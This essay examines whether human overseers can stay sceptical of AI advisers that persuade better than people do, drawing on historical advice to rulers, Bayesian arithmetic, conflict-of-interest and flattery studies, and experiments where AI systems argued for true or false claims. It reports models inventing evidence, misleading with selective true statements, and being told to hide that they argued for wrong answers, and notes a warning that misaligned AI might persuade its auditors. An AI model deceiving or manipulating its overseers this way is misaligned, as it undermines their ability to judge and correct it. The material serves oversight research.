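# Whether human overseers can stay sceptical of AI advisers that persuade better than people do

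## How a sceptical overseer handles advice

An overseer is a person who judges the recommendations or work of an adviser, either another person or an AI system, and who can accept, reject or correct them. The adviser usually knows more about the subject, which is why the overseer asked. For example, a patient listens to a surgeon, an investor listens to a broker, and an engineer reads an AI system's explanation of code it wrote. None of them can fully redo the adviser's work, so each has to decide how far to believe the adviser.

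The decision gets harder when the adviser is an advocate, with a stake in one answer or an instruction to promote it. People often respond to advocates by discounting, or giving a recommendation less weight because of who makes it or why, as a house buyer does when the estate agent praises the roof. They also remember which advisers were wrong before, watch for flattery because the flatterer may want to use them, and ask somebody else if they are still unsure. These habits all depend on what researchers call persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and of the tactics in use.

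People developed these habits to deal with human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems are now more persuasive in text conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers. They warn that an AI system with misaligned objectives, meaning goals its developers did not intend, could use persuasion on its auditors. An auditor who is as wary as ever can still misjudge how much wariness the adviser warrants.

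### What the rulers' manuals recommended

People who wrote advice for rulers worked on this problem long before anyone ran experiments on it. A ruler had to oversee ministers because the state was too big to run in person, and those ministers had their own careers and families to look after.

Chapter 23 of Machiavelli's *The Prince* is about flatterers. A prince can guard against them by letting everybody speak the truth freely, but he then loses respect, so Machiavelli proposes a middle course. The prince picks a few wise counsellors and lets only them speak freely, and only on the matters he raises. He should ask them about everything, listen patiently, show anger if one of them holds back, and then decide for himself. Refusing advice altogether works no better than listening to everyone. Machiavelli's example is the Emperor Maximilian, who consulted nobody yet never got his own way. His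 courtiers objected as soon as a plan became visible, he gave in, and he undid one day what he had done the day before.

Near the end of the chapter, Machiavelli claims that a prince who is not wise himself "cannot be well advised". If he has several counsellors, they will give him different opinions, each shaped by the counsellor's own interests, and he will be unable to correct them or see through them. A single very able counsellor might govern well for him, but would soon take the state from him. On this view, good advice comes from the judgement of the person who receives it, so an overseer with poor judgement cannot compensate by finding better advisers.

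Plutarch's *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend* gives more practical advice than Machiavelli on telling a flatterer from an honest man. Plutarch had in mind the skilled flatterer who wins the confidence of important people. His test is to change one's own opinion and watch how the other person responds. An overseer could condemn a way of life he used to praise, or find fault with a friend, and then reverse himself. A flatterer follows each time and claims to have thought so all along, while a friend decides for himself. Plutarch also suggests checking whether the person praises the overseer behind his back, and whether he praises other people for the same conduct.

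In Plutarch's test, the overseer has to reverse position without giving reasons, because an honest adviser may also change sides in response to a new argument. Plutarch does not state this condition. The test also works only on an adviser who does not recognise it.

Han Fei, a prince of the small Chinese state of Han who died in 233 BC, considered persuasion from both the adviser's side and the ruler's. The book under his name, *Han Feizi*, contains a chapter called "The Difficulties of Persuasion", which opens with the claim that knowledge and eloquence are easier than knowing the listener's mind and fitting one's words to it. A ruler who wants a reputation for virtue will despise talk of profit. One who wants profit but claims to want virtue needs more care, because he will act on advice about profit in secret while rejecting it in public. The chapter advises the persuader to emphasise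 what the ruler is proud of and pass over what he is ashamed of. The persuader can also mention several proposals close to his own and let the ruler arrive at the idea himself.

This chapter addresses ministers, while most of the others in Han Fei's book address kings, as Goldin (2013) points out in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a scholarly companion to Han Fei. Han Fei gives kings the opposite instruction. In *The Way of the Ruler* he tells them to conceal what they want, because ministers who know a ruler's desires "will put on the mask that pleases him". In *The Two Handles* he adds that a ruler who visibly favours worthy men gets a court full of men who act worthy, and can no longer tell the able from the worthless. Han Fei wants the ruler to rely on records instead of his own impressions. The minister makes a proposal, the ruler assigns the task on the strength of it, and later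 he rewards or punishes the minister according to how well the results match the proposal.

The two chapters conflict. Peter Moody observes in *Han Feizi on How to Get Your Way* that the system works only if nobody can sway the ruler through his personal desires, yet a good official has to study those desires to get a hearing. If good officials can manipulate a ruler, bad ones can too. Hiding their wishes also does little to protect listeners from an adviser who can predict their reactions from other evidence.

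Han Fei also doubted second opinions. He warned that ministers may quarrel in public to appear to have no common scheme while remaining friends in private. A ruler who uses one group of men to check another tends to fall under the control of the group doing the checking. A minister with a weak proposal may say in advance that anyone who criticises it is acting out of jealousy, so the ruler ignores the critics and the critics keep quiet.

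### The arithmetic of a convincing case

Suppose an adviser argues for 200 claims, of which 100 are true and 100 are false. The overseer finds the adviser's case convincing for 90 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones. Of the 120 convincing cases, 90 are for true claims, so after hearing a convincing case, the overseer should be 75% confident that the claim is true.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

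odds after the case = odds before × (chance of a convincing case if the claim is true ÷ chance of a convincing case if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here the odds beforehand are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3, so the odds afterwards are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Suppose a better persuader replaces this adviser and makes a convincing case for 95% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones. The ratio falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. With 100 true and 100 false claims, 95 of the 180 convincing cases are for true claims, so the overseer should be only about 53% confident in a claim argued convincingly. An overseer who remains 75% confident is overconfident by 22 percentage points. The conversation may feel no different to the overseer, since the arguments are at least as good as before, and the overseer may be applying exactly the scepticism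 learned from experience.

In this sense, an overseer can be *calibrated to human persuaders*. An overseer is calibrated when their confidence matches the facts, so that three quarters of the claims they believe at 75% are true. Someone who has dealt with salesmen and lobbyists for twenty years may be calibrated in this way, discounting what interested parties say by about the right amount for the people they have met. Because that discount is fitted to those people, there is no reason to expect it to be right for an adviser with a different ratio.

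Greater persuasive skill makes an adviser less informative only if it helps false claims proportionally more than true ones. An adviser who convinces the overseer of 99% of true claims and 33% of false ones is more persuasive than the one in the first example but exactly as informative, since the ratio is still 3. If the figures were 99% and 10%, a convincing case would justify about 91% confidence, and the overseer would be better off with the stronger persuader. There is some evidence that extra skill does help false claims more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate. This evidence is indirect because they counted inaccurate statements within arguments,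 and an argument with some false details can still have a sound conclusion.

The two percentages also depend on the overseer. An expert finds fewer bad cases convincing than a novice does, which lowers the second percentage and raises the ratio. Machiavelli's remark about the unwise prince fits here, because the same counsellor can be informative to one prince and useless to another.

Plutarch's flatterer agrees whether the overseer is right or wrong, so his ratio is exactly 1 and his agreement carries no information. If a second adviser judges independently, the overseer can multiply the two advisers' ratios. Two independent advisers with a ratio of 3 each give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, when both are convincing. If the second merely repeats the first, or secretly colludes with him as Han Fei's ministers did, the figure stays at 75%. Two independent advisers of the more persuasive kind give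 only about 56%.

An overseer can estimate the ratio from an adviser's track record, but only by learning soon after each decision whether the advice was correct. A quarter of the first adviser's convincing cases turn out to be false, compared with 47% of the better persuader's. An overseer who was dealing with the better persuader and learned every outcome would need, on average, about 26 convincing cases before the evidence favoured that conclusion by 20 to 1. Collecting that many would take a month with a weather forecaster but could take a career with an adviser on military strategy or drug safety, where many of the outcomes would never become clear.

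### Why distrusting everyone is no cure

If the old discount is too small, an overseer might trust everyone less, but this rejects good advice along with bad. Discernment, which is how much more often a person accepts true claims than false ones, helps show how much is lost. In the table below, the "ordinary" adviser has 90% of its true claims and 30% of its false ones accepted, and the "stronger" adviser has 95% and 85%.

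| What the overseer does | True claims accepted (of 100) | False claims accepted (of 100) | Discernment (points) | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every convincing case, ordinary adviser | 90 | 30 | 60 | 75% |
| Rejects half of them at random, ordinary adviser | 45 | 15 | 30 | 75% |
| Accepts every convincing case, stronger adviser | 95 | 85 | 10 | 53% |
| Rejects half of them at random, stronger adviser | 47.5 | 42.5 | 5 | 53% |
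| Accepts nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | none accepted |

Overseers who reject more claims, true and false alike, will accept fewer false ones, but the claims they accept will be no more reliable than before. A stricter standard helps only if true claims meet it more often than false ones. Demanding footnotes, for instance, would not help if the adviser could supply plausible footnotes for any claim.

An overseer who lowers their confidence to the correct 53% faces a similar limit. They no longer trust the adviser too much, which is a gain, but they know hardly more about the original question than before they asked.

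Refusing everything is still the right policy in some situations. Accepting a claim does more good than harm on average only if the odds that it is true exceed the harm of a wrong acceptance divided by the benefit of a right one. At odds of 3 to 1, the overseer can act as long as a mistake would do less than three times as much harm as a success would do good. At 1.12 to 1, the harm can be only slightly larger than the benefit, so a guard at a nuclear plant who hears a persuasive reason to open the door should probably keep it shut. But an overseer who refuses everything loses whatever the adviser could have contributed, so the policy makes little sense for someone who needs the advice.

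*Han Feizi* has several stories about the harm done by distrusting people who are right. A man named He found a piece of uncut jade and presented it to the king of Chu. The king's jeweller called it a common stone, so the king took He for a cheat and had his left foot cut off. The same thing happened under the next king, and He lost his other foot. The jade was revealed only when a third king told his jeweller to cut and polish the stone. The first two kings had relied on a second opinion when they could have had the stone cut. In another story, a rich man's wall collapsed in the rain, and his son and an old neighbour both warned him that thieves would get in. When thieves did come, the family admired the son for his wisdom but suspected the neighbour, who had given the same warning.

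Han Fei's own death is a similar story. Watson recounts in his translation, *Han Feizi*, that the king of Qin admired Han Fei's essays and was delighted to receive him when he came as an envoy. The minister Li Si then argued that Han Fei, as a member of Han's royal family, would always side with Han against Qin. An adviser's interests are a standard reason to discount his advice, but this argument came from a rival who may have had an interest of his own. The king handed Han Fei over to the law officials, Li Si sent poison to the prison, and the king regretted his decision too late.

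Economists have a formal argument that an adviser with a stake in the decision can still be worth hearing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed adviser who sends a message to an overseer, where the message itself has no direct effect on either party. Suppose a project's true cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the adviser wants the overseer to budget 10 more than the truth. An exact figure is worthless, because the adviser would add 10 to it and the overseer would know. A vague statement can still be honest. If "low" means below 30 and "high" means above 30, the overseer budgets 15 on hearing "low" and 65 on hearing "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. An adviser who knows that the cost is exactly 30 wants a budget of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so either word serves equally well. Below 30 the adviser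 does better with "low" and above it with "high", so it is in the adviser's interest to tell the truth. Crawford and Sobel showed that communication in their model always takes this form, in which the adviser reveals only the range where the truth lies. They also showed that, in the most informative case, the overseer does better as the two parties' preferences grow closer. If the adviser in the example wanted 25 more than the truth, no message would be credible. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired an error in the proof and confirmed the theorem. The argument assumes that the overseer knows how far the adviser's wishes differ from their own and reasons correctly about it. It also leaves out persuasive skill, so it describes only how the adviser's interests affect the advice.

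### How a persuasion experiment works

Experiments can test whether real people resemble the overseer in the arithmetic, and most experiments on persuasion share one design. In a typical example, the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant first rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader arguing for the statement. The conversations had two to ten exchanges and lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, the participant rated the statement again.

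The second rating alone can't show whether the arguments changed people's minds, because people often give different answers when asked the same question twice. The researchers therefore had a control group chat with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. If average agreement starts at 50 in both groups and ends at 60 among those who heard the arguments and 51 in the control group, the effect is 9 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation.

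The researchers also preregistered the experiments, which means they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. With several persuaders, ten policy issues and dozens of subgroups, some comparison will look striking by chance, and preregistration stops researchers from presenting it as the one they had planned to test.

A change on a rating scale could reflect politeness or fade by the next morning. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Other researchers measure actions rather than ratings. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to an AI persuader made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment, and they gave slightly more of their own bonus money to the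 organisation behind it.

An overseer needs to know whether advice moves people towards the truth, which this design usually can't show. A shift of 9 points shows that the persuader moved people, but most disputed policy questions have no known right answer to check the shift against. An adviser with a ratio of 3 could produce the same shift as one with a ratio of 1. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs claims already known to be true or false, and a persuader who argues as hard for the false ones as for the true ones.

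## Human advisers: disclosed conflicts, stock tips and flattered chief executives

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins to study what happens when an adviser admits to a conflict of interest. A jar of coins has an exact value, so an experimenter can measure whether advice about it moves people towards the truth or away from it. Many professions rely on disclosing conflicts. Medical researchers disclose who funds them, and stock analysts on American financial television disclose their interests in the companies they discuss. The theory is that people who know about a conflict will discount the advice by about the right amount.

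### Advice from people with a declared interest

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, described the experiment in full. The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon students. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators, who were in the overseer's position, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and wrote down their own estimate. Estimators earned more when their estimates were accurate, and so did one group of advisers. The other advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 too high. Some estimators with a conflicted adviser saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the suggestion, and others saw no note.

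The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The experimenters also paid every adviser for an accurate private guess, to measure how much of the exaggeration was deliberate. Advisers suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed when their conflict was hidden, and $7.10 more than they believed when it was disclosed.

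Cain offers two explanations for why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers who expect people to discount their advice may inflate their figure to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which an adviser who would feel guilty about misleading an unsuspecting person feels freer to do it once that person has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in follow-up experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

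The warned estimators seem to have trusted the advice less. Their estimates differed from the suggestions by $7.64 on average, compared with $5.17 when the conflict was hidden, though that difference could be due to chance. Disclosure raised the suggestions by $4.00 but increased the discount by only about $2.50. The warned estimators missed the true value by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 for those who weren't warned. They earned $1.25 a round rather than $1.59, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

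It is harder to say that they discounted the advice too little. The students tended to undervalue the jars, and even the advisers with no conflict privately guessed only $15.62. The inflated advice partly cancelled this error, so the warned estimators' average estimate was $18.14, almost exactly the true average. Their individual estimates were scattered widely above and below the true values, probably because people who distrusted the advice had only a ten-second look at the jars to rely on.

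Cain ran a second experiment, with 261 participants, on a subject that people judge better, the sale prices of four houses near the university. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses and could study a photograph, a map and a list of features for each house for as long as they liked. Advisers also had the tax valuation and the prices of similar houses. Those who had to disclose a conflict wrote the warning out by hand.

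| | No conflict (disclosed) | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Average discount by estimators | $805 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Average estimate | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

This time the warning clearly increased the discount. If the advice from advisers with no conflict is taken as honest, advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated by about $31,500, and estimators took off roughly a third of that. Advisers with a disclosed conflict exaggerated by about $51,000, and estimators took off half. Despite the larger discount, the warned estimators earned over a third less because they faced so much more exaggeration. Their average estimate was also higher, although that difference could be due to chance.

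One reason for the shortfall is anchoring, the tendency of a number people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the suggestion was random, others that its source might have wanted to sway them, and others that its source wanted a high answer or a low one. The suggested number strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference. Cain also cites a mock trial in which jurors heard a claimant's lawyer ask for either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, although the judge had told the jurors that lawyers' recommendations are not evidence. The jurors would have known that a claimant's lawyer is an advocate,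 but they had no good figure of their own to start from.

Estimators also have to guess how strongly a conflict affects a particular adviser. Cain argues that people usually picture deliberate corruption, but that much biased advice comes from advisers who believe what they say. Someone who looks for signs of lying will find none in a sincere adviser, and may discount the advice too little.

Estimators showed no sign of improving with experience in either experiment, although participants learned the true values in the last three rounds with the coins and the last two with the houses. Two or three outcomes are very few, and Cain allows that people might learn from many more. But advisers learn too, and they usually get more practice. An estate agent sees dozens of sales, while most house buyers never find out what the houses they turned down sold for.

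Later findings on disclosure are mixed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results conflict, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm in real life. They argue that experiments in which disclosure works often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If so, those experiments are a poor guide to how patients respond to a doctor's disclosure, because patients see no such obvious sign.

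Cain thinks disclosure can backfire but should help people who know how much to discount the advice. Cain expects institutional investors and experienced lawyers to know this more often than patients and house buyers do.

### Who discounts a stock tip

Share trading offers a way to check this, because professional and amateur investors read the same advice. Stock analysts publish ratings such as "strong buy", "buy", "hold" and "sell", and their ratings are generous. According to figures Cain cites, buy ratings outnumbered sell ratings by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and by 50 to 1 at the end of the decade. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy". Analysts have an extra reason to be generous when they are affiliated, meaning that their own bank is underwriting the company's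 shares (helping to sell them to investors).

*Are Small Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) used New York Stock Exchange records to examine how investors traded after analysts published their ratings. It used trade size to separate institutions, such as pension funds, from individuals. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing unusual after a "buy", and sold after a "hold", so they treated each rating as about one step worse than its wording. Small traders took the ratings literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold". Large traders also discounted favourable ratings more heavily when they came from affiliated analysts, while small traders made no distinction. As a result, small traders earned abnormally low returns.

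By reading "hold" as bad news, the institutions got useful information from a biased scale, which they could not have done by distrusting every rating. They also decided how much to discount a rating based on the analyst's interests. The overseer in Crawford and Sobel's model does the same, but the individual investors did not.

Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since companies name their underwriters when they sell shares to the public. But institutions have more reason to look. Correcting a bias that costs 1% of an investment is worth $100,000 to a fund with $10 million in the shares and $50 to a person with $5,000 in them. The fund can pay someone to study analysts, while the individual would lose money by spending an afternoon on it.

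Institutions also see many more outcomes. Suppose independent analysts' picks beat the market 55% of the time and affiliated analysts' picks only 50%. An investor who tracked the affiliated analysts' picks would need about 600 results, on average, before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1. A large fund might collect those in a year. Someone who follows 20 tips a year would need 30 years, and would probably blame bad luck for the losses long before then.

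Analysts also forecast company earnings, and a forecast is easier to check than a rating because the company later publishes the actual figure. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, found that small traders follow the ratings but not the forecasts the same analysts issue at the same time, so individuals relied on the advice that was harder to check. Using a forecast also takes some skill, because the investor has to work out what the earnings imply for the share price, whereas anyone can act on the word "buy". Trading records can't separate the effects of skill, stakes and experience, since institutions tend to have all three.

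### Flattery and bad news

Chief executives of large companies also have skill, experience and a great deal at stake, but flatterers can still influence them. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, surveyed the heads of US companies with sales above $100 million and analysed 451 responses. They also surveyed the people who might flatter these executives, mainly board members and other top managers, and received 3,135 replies. In the previous year, the average colleague had exaggerated a compliment about the chief executive's strategic insight between three and four times, and had expressed agreement on strategy without fully sharing the executive's view about three times.

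Park and colleagues measured overconfidence as the gap between how executives rated their own strategic judgement and leadership, relative to other chief executives, and how the executives' own colleagues rated them. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy when their companies fell behind competitors. Changes in strategy were tracked over two years through spending on advertising, research and equipment, among other things. Companies that kept their strategy tended to go on performing badly. Among executives of struggling companies, those who received enough flattery to reach about the top sixth were 64% more likely to be dismissed than those who received an average amount.

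The amount of flattery had almost no relation to how colleagues actually rated the executive's ability (the correlation was −0.03). An executive who counted compliments would therefore have learned almost nothing about their own judgement.

Flattered executives also heard about as much bad news as the others. Park et al. asked how often colleagues had passed on negative information about the company's performance, its competitors and its stakeholders' opinions, and the answers were not significantly related to flattery. The problem seems to be how executives interpreted the news. Park et al. suggest that an overconfident executive blames poor results on the state of the industry, or on managers who carried out a good plan badly. If that is right, accurate information alone is not enough to protect an overseer from a flatterer.

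The executives had noticed the compliments, and their counts closely matched their colleagues'. According to earlier research that Park and colleagues cite, people readily recognise flattery aimed at others but are less suspicious when they are the target. Experienced managers also make flattery hard to spot. Some present it as a request for advice, or first mention a church or political party that they and the executive have in common. Flattery can also be true but incomplete. One manager told the researchers about praising a chief executive for leading a company through a rough patch, while leaving out that the whole industry was recovering at the time.

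*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023), a series of studies with 4,612 participants, found that leaders who grant favours to flatterers risk looking naive to onlookers. A board member who watches the chief executive's meetings may therefore judge the flattery better than the chief executive does.

Park and colleagues' study was observational, so executives' overconfidence could partly cause the flattery. A very confident executive may attract praise, or enjoy the company of people who give it. The results held after the researchers controlled for narcissism and, for the 313 executives with two years of answers, for earlier overconfidence. That makes the reverse explanation less likely but does not exclude it.

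### Learning that one can be fooled

The chief executives made the common mistake of thinking that manipulation happens to other people. Cain cites a survey in which many patients similarly accepted that gifts from drug companies might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being influenced. General warnings are unlikely to help people who agree with them but see no need to apply them.

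Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues tried to correct this in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to tell advertisements that used a genuine authority on the product from those that used a false one, such as a model posing as an expert. After the training, the students found the deceptive advertisements less persuasive and the legitimate ones more persuasive, so they had become more discerning rather than just more suspicious. The effect carried over to new advertisements, lasted for some time, and held outside the laboratory. Resistance was strongest when the researchers first showed the students that a deceptive advertisement had fooled them personally. However, the students could look for a visible sign, whether the person in the advertisement was a real expert on the product, and a sincere but biased doctor would pass that test.

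Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) take a more favourable view of people's defences. In *Epistemic vigilance*, they argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against accidental or deliberate misinformation. People depend so heavily on what others tell them that communication would not remain worthwhile without some such protection. Sperber and colleagues consider other people's interests and honesty a bigger problem than their competence, because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly and a speaker can often gain by deceiving. On this view, it would be surprising if people believed whatever they heard, and in the experiments they did not. Estimators took more off the price of a house when they knew that the adviser wanted a high figure, even without training. Laboratory failures may also make people seem more gullible than they are, since outside the laboratory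 they can often choose their advisers, ask questions and walk away. However, the argument is about whether listening to others is beneficial overall, so people could still make large errors with a particular adviser or on an unfamiliar subject.

People are therefore sceptical of human advisers, but not consistently. The investors who corrected best for an adviser's interests had expertise, large stakes and a long run of outcomes to learn from. The house-price estimators had only a few dollars at stake and two rounds of feedback, and they corrected for about half of an exaggeration they had been told to expect. Chief executives had expertise and high stakes, but a company's results are such a noisy measure of one person's judgement that flattery could outweigh them. These groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, people are reliably sceptical of human advisers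 only in favourable conditions, and that is the starting point for anyone overseeing an AI adviser.

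## Conspiracy believers and quiz takers: true and false claims from the same persuader

Several research teams have had the same AI system argue for both true and false claims without telling listeners which were which. Their studies followed a well-known one in which the AI argued almost entirely for true claims.

### Talking believers out of a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had them discuss it with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. Each participant described a theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. The model condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The analysis left out anyone who answered below 50.

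Software then assigned 60% of participants to a conversation in which the model argued against their theory. The rest chatted with it about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The persuading model received the participant's reasons and rating at the start, so it could respond to that person's evidence. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

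Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. As first published, the drop was 16.8 points larger than the control group's in one experiment and 12.3 points larger in the other. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had argued with the AI ended up rating their belief below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers followed up with these participants after ten days and two months and found no significant return to the old belief. The change lasted better than the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured after political conversations.

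In June 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that alerts readers to a problem while editors investigate. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis code did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors reported the problem themselves, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but the fall of about 20% and its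 persistence for two months both stand.

This looked like good news because many psychologists had expected evidence to have little effect on conspiracy believers. On an influential view, people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy a need for certainty, control or uniqueness. But even among participants who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief in it fell by about 6 points. The AI's claims were also accurate, with a professional fact-checker rating 127 of 128 sampled claims as true and the other as misleading. In *Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people, the effect survived most of the changes researchers made to the conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to days-old theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump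 in July 2024.

The study was an incomplete test of scepticism because it measured how convincing a persuader can be with a good case, which is only one of the two percentages in the likelihood ratio. In 1.2% of cases, though, the participant had named a true theory, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, which tested LSD on unwitting citizens. The model had instructions to argue against these theories too, and belief in them did not fall significantly. The participants may have recognised a bad case, or the model may have made a weak one. With so few participants, the estimate was compatible with anything from a large fall to a large rise. Costello and colleagues named the balance between true and false persuasion as a key open question.

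### The same conversation in reverse

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. An earlier version was titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The AI argued for or against the theory, at random. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so when the AI argued for a theory, it was nearly always misleading people.

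The table gives the average change in belief, in points on the 100-point scale, and the share of false statements among those the AI made in support of a theory.

| AI system | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False statements when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
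| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage. The effects in the two directions were too similar to distinguish statistically, both for the standard GPT-4o and for the version without safeguards. OpenAI's ordinary safety measures made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Among the newer models, Gemini 3 Pro's claims were false about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6's, but it raised belief less. Inventing more evidence apparently did not make a case more persuasive, but listeners did not reliably penalise it either.

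Participants may even have liked the misleading AI better. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for a theory as stronger than the arguments against one, and said they had learned more from them. They also found the AI that argued for the theory less adversarial and no more biased. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose more after the misleading conversations. One likely reason is that they had picked theories they half believed, so an AI arguing in favour was agreeing with them. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, keeping only the conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, the AI that argued against the theory got the higher ratings. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the changes in belief.

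The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After hearing the case for a theory, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, rose to 99% after the conversation, and dropped to 10% after the correction. However, the correction came within minutes, and the correcting model had access to the transcript and the persuader's secret instructions. Overseers seldom have that much help or a notice telling them which adviser misled them.

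In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against a conspiracy theory worked about as well as before, but its arguments for one lost nearly two thirds of their effect. Part of the loss came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory, often because setting out the facts led it to argue against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute this remaining effect to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In the second experiment, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points. An overseer could therefore find every statement correct and still reach the wrong conclusion.

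GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the final experiment, behaved as if it had the accuracy instruction built in. When instructed to promote the theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. As a result, belief fell by 14 points. The model's behaviour made people safer, and nothing suggests they were more sceptical of it.

### A quiz with money at stake

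Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and nobody in those experiments lost money by being wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz in which correct answers earned money. An earlier version, with Schoenegger as first author, was titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*.

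The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some were trivia and some were forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise. Others, such as whether the Amazon or the "Oiticica" is the longest river in South America, paired a real answer with an invented one. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Claude's instructions described the quiz as a consenting role-playing game and barred it from ever admitting that it was arguing for a wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the partner's input "may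 or may not be helpful".

| | Human persuaders | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers chose the promoted answer when it was correct | 85.1% | 88.6% |
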